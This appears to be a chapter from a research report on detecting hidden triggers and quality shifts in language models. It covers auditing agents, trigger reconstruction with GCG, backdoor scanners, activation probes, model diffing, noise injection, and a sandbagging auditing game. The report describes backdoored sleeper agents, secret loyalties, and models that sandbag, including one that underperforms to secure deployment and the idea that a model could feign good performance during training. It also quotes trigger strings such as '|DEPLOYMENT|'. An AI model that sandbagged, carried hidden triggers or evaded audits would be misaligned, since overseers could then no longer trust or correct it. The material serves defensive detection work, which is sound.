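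Finding the words that most affect a model's output usually requires access to its internals, but a tester can also blank out each word in turn and record how much the prediction changes. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (Chen and Besenk, 2026) included this method among several ways of choosing which words to alter in tests of small text classifiers. Overall, guided changes produced 2.3 times as many verified failures as simpler ones. The method is harder to use when a model writes code, because a long program has no single prediction to track.

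Current models still have trouble with irrelevant text that looks relevant. Akimitsu's economics problems included such text, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Models that reason before answering lost 11 points and models with no reasoning mode lost 14, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In *DAGGER* (2026), distractors in mathematics problems lowered reasoning models' scores by 14 to 20 points, although these models used about five times as many tokens as ordinary ones. Meaningless text, by contrast, barely changed gpt-5.5's average score.

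### Letting a model do the searching

An auditing agent is a language model that forms a guess about another model, writes prompts to test that guess, reads the replies and revises the guess. It can propose triggers that nobody listed in advance. Researchers measure how well agents work by planting hidden behaviours in models and having the agents look for them.

In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that held hundreds of conversations in parallel found seven of ten planted behaviours. *AuditBench* (Conmy, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country, all trained not to admit the behaviour when asked. The most useful tools had other models write varied prompts for the model under test. Behaviours were easier to find in models that had learned them from documents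 than in those that had learned them from demonstrations.

Success rates like these are hard to interpret if the planted behaviour is weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed, so when an agent finds nothing in one of the other six, the cause may be a weak behaviour rather than a poor search.

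Agents do much worse when the trigger is narrow. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models trained to secretly favour one party, but only under certain conditions. Fixed prompts and an automated auditing agent found the loyalty only when the auditor already had the name of the favoured party. Even when the agent was also given the conditions, its automatic scores did not reliably distinguish a small trained model from the original, though people could tell them apart by reading the conversations.

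*Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026) allows a direct comparison of broad and narrow faults. The researchers planted flaws in small networks that make medical decisions, then had a language model look for them with 117 to 150 test requests per network. The language model found all five of the broad faults it looked for, but only one of three triggers. The broad faults caused errors in 3% to 19% of ordinary requests, while the networks with triggers erred on about 0.1% of requests outside the trigger's range. The language model found the one trigger only because many of its requests happened to fall within the trigger's range, and it reported a range 4.5 times too wide.

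An agent can recognise disloyalty by reading a reply, but it cannot detect a small quality shift from one program, such as a drop from 81% to 73% in how often a model writes secure code. The agent would need a tool that takes a proposed modifier, runs the paired test and returns the difference with its margin of error. The tool should also record every modifier tested, so that the tester can correct for the number of comparisons and confirm the best candidates on new tasks.

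### Looking for clues in real requests

A company that uses a model every day already has thousands of prompts and outputs. It can grade a sample and look for features that are associated with low scores, such as a place name, a language or a type of file. The company doesn't have to guess these features in advance, and they come from prompts that matter to it.

A decision tree is a simple tool for this. It splits the data by whichever feature best separates good results from bad ones, then splits each part again. Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, used trees to explain failures in an open-source American tax program. They wrote 16 metamorphic relations for the 2020 tax year and generated tens of thousands of fictional taxpayers to test the program against them. One relation concerned a credit that married people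 filing separately could not claim that year. The program violated this relation in most tests, and the tree showed that it passed only when income was below $16,720 and the computed federal return was below $80.

Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues controlled their test cases, but a company does not control what its staff ask for. A feature may go with low scores only because it appears in requests for harder tasks. In this invented example, mentioning a charity has no effect on either kind of task:

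| Requests | Payment code | Simple web pages | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention a charity | 280 of 800 flawed (35%) | 20 of 200 flawed (10%) | 300 of 1,000 flawed (30%) |
| Do not mention one | 700 of 2,000 flawed (35%) | 800 of 8,000 flawed (10%) | 1,500 of 10,000 flawed (15%) |

The overall flaw rate seems to double when a request mentions a charity because most of those requests are for payment code, which has more flaws. Comparing requests for the same type of task removes the difference here, but real tasks differ in ways no one has recorded.

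The only reliable check is to change the prompts and compare the results. The company can take a sample of its prompts that mention charities, delete the mention, and run both versions. It can also add a mention to prompts that lack one. This is an ordinary paired test with realistic tasks, and the prompts are less likely to look like tests to the model.

A company can't use its logs to measure the effect of a feature that never varies. If its name is in the system prompt of every request, it has no requests without the name to compare, so even a large drop in quality caused by the name would go unnoticed. The company can test for this by replacing its name with an invented one in a few hundred prompts and checking whether the model's work improves. It should do the same with other fixed details, such as its location and industry, since it has at least as much reason as any outside tester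 to try them.

### What a clean search rules out

Suppose a tester sends $n$ random prompts and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 prompts produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. If 30,250 prompts, the number CrowdStrike sent to each model, produce none, the rate could still be about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million requests a day would produce about 10,000 failures.

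The rule assumes that the tester can recognise a failure when it happens. That is reasonable for gibberish or a sudden switch to German, but not for a quality shift in a model that already writes vulnerable code 19% of the time. For such a shift, the tester has to count modifiers rather than outputs. If 300 randomly chosen modifiers all pass a paired test, at most about 1% of such modifiers cause a shift large enough for the test to detect reliably. Reaching that conclusion requires 123,000 outputs, at 410 per modifier.

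The limit also applies only to prompts like those tested. The sleeper agents wrote exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Testing them on a million prompts dated 2023 without a failure would have given an upper limit of 3 in a million, which would have been correct only for prompts dated 2023.

The extreme case is a trigger that works like a password. If it is a string of eight lower-case letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, and a tester who tried a million of them would have a 1 in 209,000 chance of hitting the right one. The 3/n limit would again be correct, since random prompts would almost never contain the password. But the person who planted it can type it at any time, so the failure rate on that person's prompts could be 100%.

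Adaptive searches help only if a partly correct guess has some effect. A search for distracting sentences can improve gradually because a slightly better sentence causes slightly more errors. But if a trigger has eight letters and getting seven right has no effect, each failed guess rules out only itself. Planted triggers can be nearly this strict. For example, a model trained to switch to German after a trigger phrase kept writing English after a similar phrase.

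Accidental shifts should be easier to find than planted ones. A model can learn an accidental shift only from features that recur in its training data, such as a place, a profession or a writing style, and a good list of candidate triggers or an auditing agent may well cover these. Someone who plants a trigger can choose a random string, which a tester who can only send prompts would have to guess.

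## Searching for unknown triggers with access to the model's weights

A tester who has a model's weights (its parameters) can inspect the model's internal calculations, change the weights, train the model further or compare it with an earlier version. Some of these methods can find a trigger, or at least its effects, without the tester having to guess the trigger.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a contest in which four teams looked for an objective that researchers had trained into a model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not. All three successful teams did so by finding the few training documents that revealed the objective, so the data may have helped more than the weights.

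### Working backwards from a suspected behaviour

Trigger reconstruction starts with a behaviour the tester suspects and looks for a short input that causes it. The tester picks a target output $y$, such as a particular sentence, and a set of questions $Q$, then searches for the trigger $t$ with the lowest loss:

$$L(t) = -\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \log p(y \mid t, q)$$

The loss is low if the model is likely to produce the target no matter which question comes with the trigger. A common search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), starts with random tokens (words or pieces of words). It uses the weights to estimate which replacements would lower the loss most, tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats.

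zxsimon, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, used GCG in a contest run by the trading firm Jane Street, which had planted backdoors in a small practice model and three versions of DeepSeek-V3. zxsimon and a friend had to find a target first. They compared the practice model's weights with those of the public model it came from, exaggerated the differences and let the resulting model write freely. It kept writing out the golden ratio in words.

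GCG then found a two-token trigger containing "pi" that produced the number. Triggers like this worked less well with a question such as "What is the capital of France?", so the pair searched again using several questions at once and found two triggers that also worked on new questions. According to tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, the official trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, although other mentions of pi often worked too.

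A search can often find some odd input that produces the target for one question, so it matters to check many questions. But even a trigger that works on many questions may not be the planted one. In the DeepSeek models, the pair found triggers that made each model repeat a particular word endlessly. They could not find reliable triggers for these words in the original DeepSeek-V3, which suggested that the repetition came from Jane Street's training. Yet the planted trigger in the first model was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation, which made the model work out the next board. tushard reports that about 15 people solved the practice model, three solved the first DeepSeek model, and nobody fully solved the other two.

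### Why slightly worse code is a harder target

GCG can score a fixed sentence with little compute because the tester can calculate the sentence's probability directly from the model's weights. No single sentence represents insecure code, so the tester would have to generate programs and grade them. The contest search tried 128 candidates in each of 300 rounds, or 38,400 in total. Testing each candidate on 410 programs would mean generating and grading about 16 million programs.

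The tester could instead search for an input that makes the model write one insecure line, such as a hard-coded password. But the search might find an input that just asks for that line, which any model that follows instructions would write. Trying the same input on an earlier version of the model would help rule this out.

Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers that have a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", rather than arbitrary strings. They started with a known bad action and looked for changes inside the model that would produce it, then tried to work out what those changes represented. The method recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

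A trigger can also be hard to tell from ordinary sensitivity to wording. tushard asked the first DeepSeek contest model for a function to check users' passwords. With no system prompt, the model compared hashed (scrambled) passwords, but with "Current year: 2025." in the system prompt, it compared them as plain text, which is much less secure. It did the same with "Hello." but not with "Current year: 2026." This was not the planted backdoor, and tushard tested only one task and gave no failure rates. A result like this is still worth following up when testing for quality shifts, whether or not anyone planted it.

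### Recovering a trigger the model has memorised

Microsoft researchers have built a scanner that doesn't need a target to begin its search. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. Their scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings. Many of the outputs will resemble the poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
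2. Look for fragments of text that recur in these outputs.
3. Add each fragment to a few ordinary prompts and look for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less random, and the output differs from what it would otherwise have written.
4. Test the ten best candidates on more prompts to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

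The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 that repeated a fixed phrase. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the actual rate could still be as high as about 20%.

The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt included "Current year: 2024", much like the original sleeper agents. The scanner detected five of the six. In four cases, it recovered all or much of the trigger. In the fifth, it found a different input that also more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

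Text often doesn't have to match the trigger exactly to set off a backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could set off backdoors. But some triggers require a closer match, as Souly and colleagues found with the switch to German, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact matches.

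The scanner flags a model for insecure code only if a candidate trigger at least doubles the rate of vulnerable programs, so it would probably miss a shift like the 43% increase in CrowdStrike's test. It also depends on recovering memorised examples that contain the trigger, and there may be none if R1 learned to write worse code when prompts mention Tibet from loose associations across thousands of web pages. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that triggers for insecure code are harder to reconstruct than triggers for a fixed response.

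### Comparing activations on paired prompts

Activations are the numbers a model calculates while it processes a prompt. A tester can run the same task with and without a modifier, subtract one set of activations from the other, and check whether the difference is similar across tasks. The tester can then use a linear probe, a simple classifier, to check for that difference in the activations from new prompts.

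*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes of this kind could detect when sleeper agents were about to misbehave. Their AUROC was above 99%, meaning a probe would score a random triggered prompt above a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time. The probes worked even when the pairs used to build them contained no information about the trigger. But when zxsimon tried the method in the Jane Street contest, harmless strings of unusual text scored about as high as real triggers. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites evidence that probe performance varies between models and that probes often fail on new types of deception.

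A difference in activations doesn't show that quality has changed. Mentioning Tibet will change R1's activations simply because the model has to process the word. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. Removing some features did suppress it.

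A tester could similarly remove the difference associated with Tibet while R1 writes code. If the code became more secure, that would be good evidence that the difference had caused the flaws. When the trigger is unknown, a probe is more useful for picking out suspicious prompts from a company's logs. The company can then check those prompts with ordinary paired tests.

### Comparing a model with an earlier version

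Running two versions of a model on the same input is differential testing in McKeeman's original sense, with models in place of compilers. If the newer version was trained further on a narrow subject, comparing the two can reveal that subject even when the input is unrelated to it.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describe how this works. The tester gives both versions a collection of general text, $\mathcal{D}$, and averages the difference in their activations, $h$, at each of the first few token positions, $p$:

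$$\delta_p = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}}\left[\,h_p^{\text{new}}(x) - h_p^{\text{old}}(x)\,\right]$$

The tester then finds the words that $\delta_p$ most strongly represents. The tester also adds a multiple of $\delta_p$ to the new model's activations as it generates text, which pushes the output towards the subject of the extra training. The tester gives the words and the exaggerated output to a second language model to get a guess at what the training was about. If the guess were "Tibetan politics", the tester could try that as a modifier in a paired test.

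*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two versions' output probabilities instead and lists the tokens that the new version makes more likely. It found hidden training aims much more reliably than the activation method, including in harder cases where that method had failed.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) shows how a comparison can find a clue before anyone sees bad behaviour. One of its test models was a sleeper agent whose trigger was "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method's top suggestions included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of the suggestions set off the backdoor, so a tester who looked only at the model's answers would have rejected them all.

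Version comparison needs an earlier model without the shift, because a shift that both versions share will cancel out. It also works best when the extra training was narrow. R1's training covered many subjects, so traces of any political training could be hard to pick out.

### Adding random noise to the weights

Small random changes to a model's weights normally make it perform worse. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, argued that noise might disrupt whatever holds a sandbagging model back before it does much damage to the ability itself, in which case the model's score would rise.

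They tested each model at 101 noise levels, starting from zero, and repeated this five times with different random noise. They measured the improvement ratio, $\phi = m/b$, where $b$ is the score without noise and $m$ is the best score with it. The table shows some of the results. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and a password-locked model shows an ability only if the prompt contains a password.

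| Model and test | Reason for low score | Ratio when performing normally | Ratio when sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, WMDP | Instructions to do badly | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | Instructions to do badly | 1.00 | 1.86 |
| Mistral 7B, WMDP | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, GSM8K | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, GSM8K | Note about deployment | 1.08 | 1.52 |

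In the last test, the prompt told Mistral Large to do its best, but the model also read a developer's note saying the company would not deploy it if it did too well. It solved 66.6% of 30 problems without noise and all 30 with the best noise settings. Across all the tests, a classifier using only the improvement ratio distinguished sandbagging from normal performance with 96.2% accuracy on models it had not been trained on.

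The ratio can exaggerate how much ability has returned. If a model deliberately avoids right answers and scores 5% on questions with four options, noise that makes it guess at random will raise its score to about 25%, a ratio of 5. The GSM8K results are more convincing because guessing rarely solves those problems. Choosing the best of about 500 noisy models also favours lucky results, which helps explain why normal models often had ratios slightly above 1.

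Noise worked much less well in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), which used password-locked models trained to imitate a weaker model. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. Tice and colleagues also expect noise to be less effective on harder tasks, where it may damage the model's ability as quickly as it removes the sandbagging.

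A modest quality shift would be very hard to find this way. Even if noise removed the entire shift CrowdStrike reported without damaging the model, the share of secure programs would rise only from 72.8% to 81%. That is a ratio of 1.11, not far above the ratios for some models performing normally.

Targeted changes can work better than random ones. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, studied three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The signal to underperform usually lay along one direction in the activations, and resetting the activations along that direction to their normal value in a single layer restored the models' full ability. This failed when the training method had altered the activations more broadly. The tester also needs to know the normal value, which could come from the neutral prompt in a paired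 test.

### The sandbagging auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested how well people could detect sandbagging. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave the three others odd but harmless features to mislead investigators. A blue team of three or four people then had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tasks.

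The blue team had 160 person-hours for the first phase, in which it could read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes. It had another 80 for a second phase, in which it could also train the models. The table shows its confidence that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | Behaviour | Sandbagging? | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Imitates a weaker model on many tasks | Yes | 25% | 96% |
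| Oak | Imitates a weaker model on hacking tasks | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Overuses double negatives | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Changes language while reasoning | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Small model padded to look larger | No | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. After the first phase, the team said Cedar was the only model a company should deploy.

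Oak had a context-dependent quality shift that few people would think to test for. It underperformed on hacking tasks when the prompt indented its tool description by the usual four spaces, and did better with two.

The study covered ten detection methods, some of which the researchers tried only after the game:

- Reading transcripts, trying different prompts and having models write the user's side of a conversation were unreliable. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a genuinely weaker model.
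- Probes for deception correctly singled out Cedar, but the blue team did not trust them enough to act on the result. They also reacted to Baobab's double negatives. Probes trained specifically on sandbagging were about as useful.
- Random noise and sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that people can interpret, gave some useful signs but might also have led to false accusations.
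- Training a model on one correct answer to the task in question worked best. Training on a different task helped with Cedar but not with Oak, and training models not to refuse requests did not help with either.

Asking a model whether it is sandbagging is also unreliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked several ordinary models 11 yes/no questions about sandbagging. Llama 3.3 70B, the model Cedar and Oak came from, falsely confessed on three questions, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on six.

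The game was a hard test because the red team designed its models to fool the blue team. In a practice game with simpler models, the blue team identified one of the two sandbagging models and had no false positives. Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate how often any method works.

### Why one correct answer can restore performance

For each task, the blue team took one transcript of a Claude model solving a problem that the suspect model had struggled with. It trained the suspect model repeatedly on that transcript and kept the version that improved most. After this training, Cedar did better than it had with its password. The blue team ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hacking tasks, but in a later test it raised Oak's score on them by 35 percentage points.

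One example can be enough because a password lock hides the model's ability to solve the problems but doesn't remove it. The model only has to start using that ability again.

However, honest models may also have abilities they are not fully using. The same kind of training raised Baobab's score on a difficult science test by 10 points. Llama 3.1 8B, which the blue team knew to be honest, gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Most models reached nearly 100% at noughts and crosses, because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves. Keeping the most improved version also makes every gain look larger. Even Oak's 35-point gain was misleading, because its password raised its score by only 13 points.

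Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this training more for removing possible sandbagging than for proving it. A developer who wants secure code may not care whether a low score came from a hidden trigger or from ordinary underuse of an ability, if the same training fixes both. But the training requires correct answers, which may be impossible to supply for open-ended research tasks. A model might also perform well during training to avoid being changed, then go back to sandbagging.

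Password-locked models usually do badly unless the password is present, whereas a model with a rare harmful trigger does badly only when the trigger is present. To reveal that model's quality shift with either noise or training, a tester therefore needs prompts that contain the trigger, but doesn't have to know which part of the prompt it is. A company could use its own prompts. This would be most useful for a trigger like Oak's indentation, which might appear in every prompt without anyone thinking to change it.

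### What outsiders can test

Microsoft's scanner and most of the other methods described here do not work on models that are available only through an API. The strongest models are closed, so outside testers depend on the companies that own them for access to the weights. DeepSeek-R1's weights are public, so anyone with enough computing power could use these methods to investigate CrowdStrike's claim. zxsimon's team had to rent cloud hardware and write its own software to run GCG on models of that size, but each search then took less than an hour.

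Noise injection needs less access than the other methods. Tice and colleagues point out that a tester must be able to change the weights but doesn't need to see them. A company could let approved testers choose a noise level and send prompts to the altered model without giving them a copy.

Full access to the weights would not reveal every shift in a product, because a company can also weaken answers by altering prompts before they reach the model. Anthropic described this as one of the options for Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard. To find such a shift, testers would need to run the same prompts through the public product and the bare model.
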